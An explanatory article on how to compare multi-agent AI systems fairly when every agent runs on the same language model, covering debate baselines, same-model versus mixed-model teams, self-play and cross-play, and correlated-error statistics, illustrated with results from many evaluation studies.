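# Fair comparison in multi-agent AI evaluation when every agent runs on the same model

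## What is being compared when all agents run on one model

A multi-agent AI system is a group of two or more AI agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment. Developers build these groups to write software, answer exam questions or negotiate prices, and researchers evaluate them by setting them tasks and scoring the results. In many of these evaluations, every agent runs on the same large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers do this mainly so that differences in score cannot come from differences between models. They disagree about how much they can learn from these scores about groups that mix models.

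### The parts of an agent and of a team

*Agents with Feelings?* (2026) studies personality and emotion prompts in software teams made up of a planner, a coder and a reviewer. The planner writes a single plan, which the coder turns into a program. The program then runs against a set of public tests, and the reviewer receives the results and suggests revisions. This loop repeats until the reviewer accepts the program or the team runs out of rounds. Private tests that no agent sees determine the final score.

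Each of these agents has a base model, the language model that produces its decisions, and a scaffold, which is everything else: the prompts, tools, memory, and control code that calls the model and acts on its output. Engineers often use "harness" to mean much the same thing as scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the popular formula, agent = model + harness. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. If the coder writes a bad program, the cause might be a weak model or a clumsy prompt, and the score alone doesn't show which. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) addresses this problem by varying models and scaffolds independently on a fixed set of tasks, which few studies do.

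A team also has a composition, meaning which base model each agent uses. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) represents each agent as a triple (b, p, τ) of base model, system prompt and tools, and collects the base models of a workflow W into a set B(W). The workflow is homogeneous (a same-model team) if that set has one member, |B(W)| = 1, and heterogeneous (a mixed-model team) if it has more. According to the same paper, most current systems are homogeneous.

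The set B(W) does not record which model fills which role, which can matter. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, paired a coder with a tester on 17 engineering programs, with five attempts at each. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. With the roles swapped, under the same prompts and limits, it was 84.7%. The gap is small (six failed attempts out of 85 versus ten), but its direction is odd, because in solo trials Fable was the better coder and Astra wrote much better tests. Hamdi and colleagues did not run a pair with one model in both roles, so their figures cannot show how much of the pairs' success came from having a tester at all and how much from the tester being a different model.

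### Three objects of comparison

To find out which base model makes the better programming team, an evaluator can run the planner, coder and reviewer all on model A, then all on model B. She keeps the scaffolds fixed, along with the coordination method, meaning the rules by which the agents divide the work, exchange messages and reach a joint answer. All agents within a team run on the same model, but the model changes from one team to the next. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used this design in its first main experiment, which ran five models through six scenarios with the agents always communicating over the same mesh of direct links. In the research-proposal scenario, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.13% and GPT-3.5-turbo 70.20%. These scores measure how well each model performs when it fills every role and works only with copies of itself. A model that plans very well but reviews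 badly would get a middling score, and the total would not show why.

If the question is instead how a team should organise itself, the base model has to stay the same across arrangements, since otherwise a better score might only reflect a better model. The second main experiment in *MultiAgentBench* compared four arrangements on the research scenario: a star, in which one central planner hands out the work; a tree of planners and sub-planners; a chain, in which each agent passes its decision to the next; and the mesh. The mesh did best overall and the tree worst. A ranking like this reflects differences between the arrangements, but only as they perform with the model in use.

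An evaluator may also want to compare individual agents within a group. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents that had to bargain and cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Entrants supplied only the scaffold, and the organisers ran every entry on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, so the contest ranked scaffolds. They scored one agent at a time, called the focal agent, while others served as its partners. Agents playing the focal agent's strategy were the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios, where the organisers chose the partners' strategy.

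Agents in a group can also be compared by how much each contributes to the joint result. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built teams in which every agent ran on GPT-5.4, then removed agents, changed their base model or rewrote their prompts. These interventions gave different results for which agents were important. In teams with a central orchestrator on a Minecraft planning test, removing agents concentrated importance in a few roles (0.580 on a scale where 1 means equal shares), while changing their model spread it almost evenly (0.929). This makes sense because a team may fail without its orchestrator but perform about as well when a different model fills that role. Even in a same-model team, then, which agent matters most depends on the change being tested.

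### Equal conditions and an equal chance

In multi-agent evaluation, a comparison is fair if it does not favour a contestant for reasons irrelevant to the question. This is separate from social bias, such as treating people differently by sex or ethnic group, so a fair comparison could rank two badly biased systems.

Even the narrow meaning covers both identical conditions and conditions that suit every method equally well. A shared base model can provide the first without the second, because it can fit one method better than another. The clearest figures on this concern multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own, and then vote or submit to a judge.

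Researchers usually compare debate with simpler uses of the same model. The simplest is a direct answer, and another is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. The most demanding comparison is with self-consistency, which samples several independent answers from the model and takes the most common one. This comparison matters because a debate also calls the model many times, so part of any gain might come from the extra attempts rather than the discussion.

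Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran three debate methods and these baselines on the same base models in *M3MAD-Bench*. Averaged over seven text-only data sets, an ordinary collaborative debate among three agents beat the direct answer on all five models, by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points. Most of that lead disappeared against a majority vote over five samples, where the debate scored between 0.2 points lower and 1.3 points higher.

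A second method in the same study, which the researchers label Div-MAD, assigns two agents to opposite sides and makes them argue. It lost to the direct answer on every model, but by very different amounts:

| Base model | Direct answer (%) | Div-MAD (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 51.0 | 38.2 | 12.8 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 57.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 45.3 | 12.9 |
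| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 63.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 60.1 | 6.1 |

The choice of shared model can help or handicap a contestant, even though both contestants in each row used the same one. Testing only on the smaller Qwen model would show Div-MAD losing badly, while testing only on the larger one would show a near tie. Raw strength does not fully explain the pattern, since GPT-4o-mini gave the best direct answers and still showed a gap of six points.

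A shared model does not equalise effort either. Li and colleagues kept each method's official settings: five samples for the majority vote, three agents and two rounds for the collaborative debate, and two agents and three rounds for Div-MAD. They recorded text and time separately, so a reader can at least see how much of each a method used.

### One model, different agents

A planner, coder and reviewer that run on the same model can still have different instructions, tools, information and memories of the work so far. In the coder-and-tester design of Hamdi and colleagues, which does not require two models, each agent kept its own conversation history, and the tester received the compiled program without the source code.

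Such differences may have improved results in *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early debate system. It used small panels of agents to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, and the researchers compared the verdicts with those of human judges on 80 open-ended questions. A single ChatGPT agent agreed with the humans 53.8% of the time, as did two agents with the same role description who discussed each case over two turns. With different personas, agreement rose to 60%. That is only five more questions out of 80, so it is suggestive at best. The identical pair's lack of improvement is easy to believe, because the researchers had turned off random variation in the model's output, which probably left two copies with the same instructions little to disagree about.

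ChatEval tested only groups in which every agent ran on the same model, either GPT-4 or ChatGPT. Chan and colleagues write that "we focus on homogeneous groups of LLMs" and leave mixed groups of strong and weak models to future research. They compared their method with a single-agent baseline on each model separately. Discussion raised agreement from 53.8% to 60.0% with ChatGPT and from 61.3% to 63.8% with GPT-4, but these results don't show how a panel combining the two models would perform.

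*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves that, under certain conditions, a single conversation that swaps in each agent's prompt in turn will produce the same transcripts, with the same probabilities, as separate agents running on the same model. This is because the model receives the same prompt and history at every step in both set-ups. The proof requires tools that behave predictably, a rule for choosing the next speaker that depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and either deterministic output or shared randomness. It also assumes that every agent sees the whole history, so it doesn't cover cases where agents have different information, such as a tester who cannot see the source code or a negotiator with a secret reserve price.

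### Self-play and cross-play

The agents discussed so far have mostly been teammates with different jobs. When studying how an agent deals with others, evaluators distinguish self-play, where its partners or opponents are copies of itself, from cross-play, where they are different agents. Copies can still take different roles, as in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), where two instances of one model debate a topic as supporter and opposer. Their debate serves as the baseline for debates between different models.

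Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a small game to show the difference between coordinating with a copy and coordinating with a stranger. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. They have never agreed on what the light means. Gemini 3 Pro consistently treated "on" as "cat", so it coordinated well with its own copies. In a recorded game with Gemini as Alice and GPT-5.2 as Bob, GPT-5.2 took "dog" as the natural reading of "on". Two strangers would do better to remove the wall and get a certain 5 points, but testing an agent only with its own copies may never reveal that it doesn't take this precaution.

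In competitive games, self-play can instead lower a model's score, because a copy may be a harder opponent than a different model. *SocialGym* (2026) includes Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority, the werewolves, tries to deceive the other players. Playing as the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of games against other models and 37% against itself. The self-play score depends on how well the model deceives, how well it detects deception, and how the game is balanced between the two sides.

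Agents can share a model without being in self-play, however, because their instructions and strategies can differ. The final of the Concordia contest was a cross-play round among the leading entries, which had different scaffolds but all ran on Gemma 2. A test of this kind does not show what happens when the models differ as well.

Evaluators have taken three positions on what to do about this. One is to give every agent the same model, so that model capability cannot explain a difference in score. Another is to test mixed teams too, because real products already combine models (Hayler and colleagues give the example of the coding tool Cursor) and results from teams running on one model may not carry over to them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that an evaluator should decide what claim the score has to support before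 deciding what to hold fixed.

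## The case for giving every agent the same model

If an evaluator tests a debate on a strong model and a single agent on a weak one, the difference in models could explain the result instead of the difference in methods. Running both methods on the same model removes this confound.

This confound can be much larger than the effect under study. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimated that the base model accounted for 81% of the variation in coding agents' ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing of the two for 5%, among agents whose models and scaffolds each appeared in at least two combinations. *MASEval* (2026) found, however, that within one capability tier, the choice of agent framework mattered about as much as the choice of model. But an evaluator using different models would first have to establish that they were equally good at her task, which is unnecessary when every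 agent runs on the same model.

The argument only requires every method to use the same agents, which could run on a mixture of models. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) built 20 agents from four models and five prompting styles, and ran the same 20 under every communication pattern. A difference between patterns therefore could not come from a different mix of agents. The reasons for preferring one model to a fixed mixture are mostly practical.

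Giving every agent the same model makes it clear which single agent to compare the team with. A team of five different models could be compared with its best member, its average member or all five in turn, and whether teamwork appears to help depends on that choice. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, give this as a reason for using one model in their main experiments, since a mixed team would need separate baselines for each model family. Using one model also keeps the number of conditions manageable. Three roles and five candidate models allow 125 different teams, but only five of those use a single model throughout.

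Cost is another reason to use one model, because even a single-model comparison can be expensive. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on GPT-4.1, and its usage figures imply a total of about 2.2 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for). Repeating the experiment on a second model could roughly double the cost.

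Using fewer models also makes a study easier to complete and repeat. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) set out to test nine models in five arrangements. Anthropic retired one of the models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2026, which left five of the 45 combinations missing on each of two benchmarks. In a study of mixed teams, the retirement would have removed every team that included that model.

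### The argument as a formula

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write an agent's score as a sum of separate effects. They were studying single agents on medical tasks, but the same formula works for multi-agent methods:

score = average + method effect + model effect + interaction + run error

The overall average covers all methods and models. The method effect is how far a method's average across all models is above or below the overall average, and the model effect is the same difference for a model's average across all methods. The interaction is what remains for a particular method-model pair, so it is positive when a method suits a model unusually well. Run error is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

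When two methods run on the same model, subtracting one score from the other cancels the model effect. Leaving run error aside:

A's lead on a shared model = difference in method effects + difference in interactions

If they run on different models, the difference in model effects stays in the result. A small invented example shows how misleading that can be:

| | Strong model | Weak model | Average |
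|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Method B | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| Average | 68 | 62 | 65 |

The methods have equal average scores, so both method effects are zero. The model effects are +3 for the strong model and −3 for the weak one. A on the strong model beats B on the weak one by 6 points (70 against 64), and that lead is due entirely to the models. Swapping the models would instead give B a 6-point lead (66 against 60).

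A shared model prevents this error, but the example also illustrates the main objection to relying on one. A leads by 4 points on the strong model and B leads by 4 on the weak one, even though both comparisons are properly controlled. These leads come entirely from the interactions, which are +2 for A on the strong model and B on the weak one, and −2 for the other two pairs. An evaluator who tested on only one of the models would see a method effect where there is none.

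### A controlled comparison on GPT-4.1

Fu and colleagues' BenchAgent framework is a good example of what the control can achieve. They rebuilt six published multi-agent methods on common software and compared each with a single agent called Core. All seven used GPT-4.1, with the same tasks, scoring rules and available tools. Each call to Core had the same step limit, but a method could call it several times, so Fu and colleagues measured token use as an outcome instead of fixing it in advance. The main experiment, which they ran three times, covered ten benchmarks with 3,302 questions on subjects such as mathematics, reading and programming.

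The table also includes their results on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching the web, reading files and using tools. They ran GAIA once on GPT-4.1 and once on Qwen3-32B, an open model.

| Method | Ten benchmarks, GPT-4.1 (%) | Tokens relative to Core | GAIA, GPT-4.1 (%) | GAIA, Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core (single agent) | 76.7 | 1.00 | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7 | 1.27 | 36.4 | 24.2 |
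| ChatEval | 74.9 | 4.34 | 38.2 | 19.4 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7 | 1.39 | 37.0 | 17.6 |
| Jarvis | 69.3 | 0.36 | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| CAMEL | 68.6 | 0.33 | 39.4 | 25.5 |
| AutoGen | 67.9 | 0.49 | 35.8 | 18.8 |

Five of the six multi-agent methods did worse than the single agent on the ten benchmarks, and a weaker model can't explain the gap because every agent ran on the same model. The exception, EvoAgent, evolves its agents' prompts and beat Core by about 3 points in each of the three runs. Repeating the runs was useful because the first version of *Do More Agents Help?* could not distinguish EvoAgent's lead from the uncertainty of a single run. About two-thirds of the lead came from one reasoning benchmark, BBH, where EvoAgent got 65 more of the 400 questions right.

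The totals hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval scored 85.3% on an instruction-following test, where Core scored 63.1%, but only 4.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where Core scored 48.9%. These results also come from the rebuilt versions of the methods, which may perform differently from the originals in their own software.

### Different shared models, different winners

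On GAIA, the best method changed with the model. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and passes it to executors, solved 77 tasks on GPT-4.1, while Core solved 62. On Qwen3-32B, Jarvis solved 43 and Core 51, and no multi-agent method beat the single agent. CAMEL and ChatEval also beat Core on GPT-4.1 and fell behind it on Qwen3-32B, but their leads on GPT-4.1 were only three tasks and one task, which could easily be chance. The reversal for Jarvis is harder to attribute to chance, although it too rests on one run per model.

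Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for such reversals. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs are joined together, agents under a central orchestrator, agents who discuss the task as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. Across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. A stronger model leaves a team fewer mistakes to correct, but the agents still have to coordinate. The same team could therefore beat a single agent when both use a weak model and lose when both use a strong one.

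The threshold is only a rough guide. On a benchmark of office tasks, a single agent averaged 62.9%, well above the threshold, but agents discussing the work as equals did slightly better, at 66.4%. The statistical model behind the threshold explained about 37% of the variation in the results Kim and colleagues held back for testing.

They also found that the best arrangement differed between model families, even though they describe the effects of coordination as largely independent of the model. These findings are compatible because the second is about how quickly scores rise as models become more capable, not which arrangement scores highest. That rate was nearly the same for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models.

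The task mattered more than the family for whether teams helped at all. On financial analysis, a central orchestrator raised the average score in all three families:

| Model family | Single agent | Central orchestrator | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.465 | 0.790 | 69.9% |
| Anthropic | 0.280 | 0.636 | 127.5% |
| Google | 0.280 | 0.740 | 164.3% |

On a Minecraft planning test, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on average than a single agent. An evaluator with access to only one model family would probably have reached the right general conclusion about both tasks but could have badly misjudged the size of the benefit.

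*DITING* (2025), which used agents to judge translations of web novels, is a smaller example. A debate between agents agreed with human judges more closely than a single agent did when the model was DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o. With DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the three at this task, the two methods did about equally well.

The best team size may also depend on the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system that chooses a team for each question. The system first gives the base model 48 test questions, arranged from easy to hard in four subject areas, and records which it answers correctly. It combines this record with the new question to estimate how likely the model is to succeed alone. The estimate guides which roles the system activates and which agents exchange messages.

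On three stronger models, the system used 36% fewer tokens than G-Designer, an earlier method that also designs a team for each question, and average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.0%. Without the record of the model's abilities, the system used about two and a half times as many tokens and its average accuracy fell by 3 points. This suggests that a fixed team would be needlessly large for some models. However, Wang and colleagues trained the system to activate fewer roles on questions that the model usually answers correctly alone, so the smaller teams are not an independent discovery. Accuracy did not suffer, which supports using fewer roles on those questions.

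Their results also suggest that rankings don't always change with the model. On all six models they tested, their system came first, G-Designer second and the model alone last. Its lead over G-Designer ranged from 0.6 points on GLM 5.1 to 7.2 points on Gemma-3-12B, or from one question to eleven on a test of only 153.

These studies do not show how common reversals are, but *Model or Scaffold?* estimates how much results depend on the pairing of model and scaffold, which is what makes reversals possible. The model accounts for 81% of the total variation and the pairing for 5%, so the pairing makes up roughly a quarter of the variation that remains once the model is fixed. One scaffold, from the company EPAM, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. These figures are for coding agents, and the pairing's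 share could be larger or smaller for ways of organising a team.

The problem also arises when evaluators fix the scaffold to compare models. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks to a common scaffold. On a customer-service test, the published scores were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the common scaffold, GPT-3.5-Turbo led by 55.7% to 28.7%. Transcripts suggested that GPT-4o's longer outputs sometimes delayed its tool calls or broke the required format.

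### Repeating the test on several shared models

Defenders of the same-model design can accept all of this and still keep the control by running every method on one shared model, running them all again on another, and reporting each set of results separately. In the invented example, testing on both models would reveal the equal averages and the change of winner. If one method wins on every model, the evaluator has some evidence of a general advantage. If the winner changes, she can say which method suits which model, which may help someone choosing a system more than an average would.

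Adding more questions on the same model makes the score more precise but does not change the interaction, so it is not a substitute. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found a similar problem in rankings of models that rely on a narrow range of scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the ranking by at most about 0.10. Repeated runs are also necessary, because a shared model does not remove run error. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways for agents to share information and found no detectable effect, but the relevant subsets had only 8 to 17 informative pairs of results, so a real benefit could have gone unnoticed.

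Nguyen and colleagues followed this approach in their September 2026 study of creative writing and idea generation, which tested whether debate makes answers better but more alike. They write that using one model let them "cleanly isolate the effect of debate dynamics" from differences in ability. Five copies of a model debated each prompt over two rounds of revision, and a judge running on the same model picked the best answer. They compared this with a vote in which the judge chose among five independent answers. Both methods therefore used the same model and the same kind of selection, but differed in whether the agents read each other's work.

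Each method ran 15 times per prompt. A larger model graded answer quality, and a diversity score estimated the number of distinct answers in a set of five, from 1 (all identical) to 5 (all completely different). With Qwen3-8B, debate raised the quality of scientific ideas from 67.2 to 74.0 and lowered their diversity from 2.58 to 2.47.

They then repeated the test on three more shared models, for a total of four models from three families, each tested on four benchmarks. The main finding held, with debate beating the vote on quality in all 16 combinations. Diversity was lower in 15 and tied in one, though some of the differences were tiny. Debate's advantage over a single agent that criticised and revised its own work was less consistent. With Qwen3-8B, debate produced better answers on every benchmark, but with the small model Llama-3.2-3B, the single agent came out slightly ahead on two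 of the four.

Even so, every team in these repeats consisted of copies, and some methods depend on that. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must divide up targets without communicating. Copies of one model tend to pick the same target, collide, and then revise their choices in the same way. They solved this by having each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and take the part that matches its role. Copies readily arrive at the same division because they reason alike, but agents that reason differently may not, at least at first. Success with many models, each tested in a team of copies, would therefore not guarantee success in a mixed team.

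Nguyen and colleagues checked for this possibility by building a team of five agents, one each from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo model families. They tested it on scientific ideas and on practical problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects.

| Agents | Task | Quality: vote | Quality: debate | Diversity: vote | Diversity: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of Qwen3-8B | Scientific ideas | 67.2 | 74.0 | 2.58 | 2.47 |
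| Five copies of Qwen3-8B | Practical problems | 66.9 | 76.3 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| Five different models | Scientific ideas | 79.2 | 85.6 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Five different models | Practical problems | 78.8 | 84.1 | 2.89 | 2.63 |

The main finding held in the mixed team, where debate still improved quality and reduced diversity. The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose also still worked. It gives each agent a fixed style of thinking and shows it only the two answers least like its own. This raised diversity to 3.91 on scientific ideas and 3.08 on practical problems, with quality close to that of ordinary debate.

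This test covered only one mixed team on two of the four benchmarks, and its results do not include the self-revising agent that had rivalled debate on Llama. The mixed team's higher scores also do not show that mixing models improves creative work. The team scored 85.6 on scientific ideas after debate, compared with 74.0 for the copies of Qwen3-8B, but five copies of Gemma-3-12B, which was also in the mixed team, had reached 82.5.

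## The case for testing teams of different models

The creative debates of Nguyen and colleagues worked in much the same way among copies of one model as in a team of different models. Supporters of mixed-team testing doubt that this holds for methods in general. Some methods work by combining the knowledge of different agents, and agents running on one model have mostly the same knowledge. Testing such a method on a single model removes the differences it depends on, and may lead an evaluator to conclude that the method is useless.

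Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-MAS*, give the example of a model that has a basic fact wrong, which other agents running on that model are unlikely to correct. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compare debate to human discussion, which benefits from people's different knowledge and experience. On this view, a same-model test is a poor measure of debate's value because it leaves out those differences.

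### Why correlated errors matter

The statistical form of the argument concerns correlated errors, meaning that agents are wrong on the same items more often than would happen by chance. Suppose n agents each estimate a number and the team answers with the average. Each agent's error has the same variance, σ² (its average squared size, if errors are zero on average), and any two agents' errors have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

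The variance of the team's error includes n terms for the individual agents and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With m fully independent agents, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Five agents with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.2, they are worth 5/1.8, or about 2.8. Adding agents to the first team cannot close this gap, because a team with correlation r is never worth more than 1/r independent estimates. At 0.6 that limit is about 1.7, so five agents with a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than any number of agents with a correlation of 0.6.

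*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to repeated answers from a single model, as in self-consistency. On a set of school maths problems, 32 answers were enough to reach 96% to 98% of the ceiling. The model produces each answer to a question independently, but the answers are correlated across questions because some questions are easier for it than others.

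Yu and colleagues also reduced the correlation without changing the model. Using different prompt templates lowered it in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average. A same-model team with varied prompts may therefore be less correlated than one that repeats the same prompt. With five agents, though, cutting a correlation of 0.6 by 16% would only raise the number of effective estimates from about 1.5 to 1.7.

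The formula holds if all agents are equally accurate, all pairs are equally correlated and the team weights every estimate equally. Mixed teams often don't meet the first condition. Adding a much weaker model could lower the correlation and still make the team's answer worse.

The formula also says nothing directly about how often a vote will be right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals from language models, derives the exact figure for a majority of three voters who are each right with probability p, under a standard model of correlated votes:

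chance that the majority is right = p[p + r(1 − p)][3 − 2p + r(2p − 1)] / (1 + r)

If three voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time with independent votes, 74.5% at a correlation of 0.2 and 70.8% at 0.6. If each is right only 40% of the time, correlation helps, raising the majority's accuracy from 35.2% with independent votes to 39.5% at 0.6. At a given correlation, the effective number of voters is the same in both cases, but when independent voters are usually wrong, their majority is wrong even more often than each voter alone. In the trading data, three votes had a correlation of 0.96, making them worth 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if they had been independent.

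When a question has more than two possible answers, the most common answer can win without a majority. Suppose there are four options, agents are right half the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other three. Yu and colleagues calculate that the right answer then gets three votes for every vote each wrong answer gets. This advantage shrinks if the agents favour the same wrong answer. The correlation r doesn't capture that, because it measures only whether agents are wrong together, not whether they choose the same wrong answer.

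Different models also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0%, while its best member scored 71.8%. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes. Mixing models reduces shared errors only to the extent that copies of one model would have had more correlated errors.

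### Debate with one model and with two

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a lack of variety among the models had limited the performance of debate methods. In February 2025 they published a comparison of five methods on nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They ran each method three times on each of four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1), with about six model calls per question.

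When every agent ran on the same model, no multi-agent method beat a single agent using chain-of-thought prompting in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues counted a win only if the lead was statistically significant, so some of the remaining results were ties. Self-consistency was even harder to beat. On GPT-4o-mini, it scored highest on five of the seven benchmarks where the researchers could use it.

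Adding agents or rounds rarely changed the outcome. Zhang and colleagues found that three of the methods corrected many wrong answers to individual questions but also overturned many right ones. The other two, Society of Minds and Exchange-of-Thought, did less of both.

They then made one change, which they call Heter-MAD. Each time an agent had to produce an output, the program picked GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random, with equal odds. The prompts and debate rules stayed the same. An agent could therefore answer with one model and revise with the other, which is not quite the same as a team in which each agent has its own model. They left out Multi-Persona, the weakest of the five methods, and averaged the results over the nine benchmarks:

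| Method | GPT-4o-mini only (%) | Llama 3.1 70B only (%) | Random mix (%) | Mix minus average of the two (points) | Mix minus the better (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | +5.8 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | +0.3 + 2.6 = +2.9 | +0.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |

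Zhang and colleagues report gains of 2.7% to 8.2% from mixing models, measured against the average of the two same-model teams. ChatEval's mixed team beat that average by 2.9 points, but its team running only on GPT-4o-mini beat it by 2.6, so mixing added only 0.3 points. Measured against the better same-model team, mixing still improved three methods but made AgentVerse worse. A single GPT-4o-mini agent reasoning step by step averaged about 77.0%, slightly above the best mixed team.

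Some evidence still suggests that agents combine their knowledge. With Society of Minds, the mixed team beat both same-model teams on four of the nine benchmarks. On one set of exam questions, it scored 70.1%, compared with 64.3% and 62.2% for the same-model teams. Most of the improvement came from questions that only one of the two same-model teams could answer. Mixing rarely helped on questions that neither could answer. All four models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the gains may differ in size with newer models.

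### A different model for each job

A mixed team can also do better because its models are good at different jobs, even if their errors are highly correlated. Ye and colleagues looked for such differences by testing 27 models on five functions that agents perform: answering, revising, combining answers, planning and evaluating. They ran more than 1.7 million evaluations across mathematics, coding, science, medicine and finance. To compare models as revisers, for example, they gave each one the same question and draft answer.

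No model was best at everything, and larger models did not always score higher. Qwen2.5-7B was the best at revising code, scoring 79.2% to the 72B version's 77.3%. Many leads were similarly small.

Ye and colleagues then took four multi-agent methods and gave each role a model that had done well at that function in that subject, without changing the prompts or workflow. The first experiment drew on four ordinary chat models. The second combined a chat model with a "reasoner", a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows averages over the five subjects, with a harder maths test in the second experiment.

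| Method | Chat models: best same-model team (%) | Chat models: mixed team (%) | Chat model and reasoner: best same-model team (%) | Chat model and reasoner: mixed team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 63.7 | 66.1 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| LLM-Debate | 64.3 | 67.3 | 53.9 | 63.3 |
| DyLAN | 62.7 | 65.9 | 54.5 | 61.9 |
| X-MAS-Proto | 60.1 | 65.9 | 48.7 | 65.0 |

These comparisons are more demanding than those of Zhang and colleagues because they measure the mixed team against the best same-model team. The mixed team did better in all eight. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where the mixed version of X-MAS-Proto (the researchers' own method) solved 70% of the problems and the better same-model version solved 23%.

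Some of this improvement probably came from fixing teams that barely functioned. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths specialist, scored 79.2% on mathematics in LLM-Debate but only 2.4% in AgentVerse. It could evidently do the maths, so it probably could not fill AgentVerse's other roles. An evaluator who used only that model would badly underrate AgentVerse, which supports testing mixed teams as well. But this is evidence that roles need suitable models, not that different models correct each other's errors.

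### Learning which partner to consult

Some methods are of little use when all the agents are alike. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer a question, choose a peer, read its answer and revise their own. An agent has to try several peers to find out which are worth consulting. When the agents chose for themselves, they tended to settle on one peer too early.

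Their remedy, MACE, is an algorithm that scores each peer on how useful it is likely to be, with a bonus for uncertainty so that agents keep trying less familiar peers. They compared it with agents that made their own choices and with a fixed arrangement in which each agent always read its neighbour's answer. The mixed team consisted of GPT-5 and three much smaller models. These are the agents' average scores after three rounds, during the phase when MACE was still learning:

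| Team and task | MACE (%) | Agents choose (%) | Fixed neighbour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, graduate science questions | 54.0 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| Four models, hard maths problems | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, hard maths problems | 47.8 | 46.9 | 46.1 |

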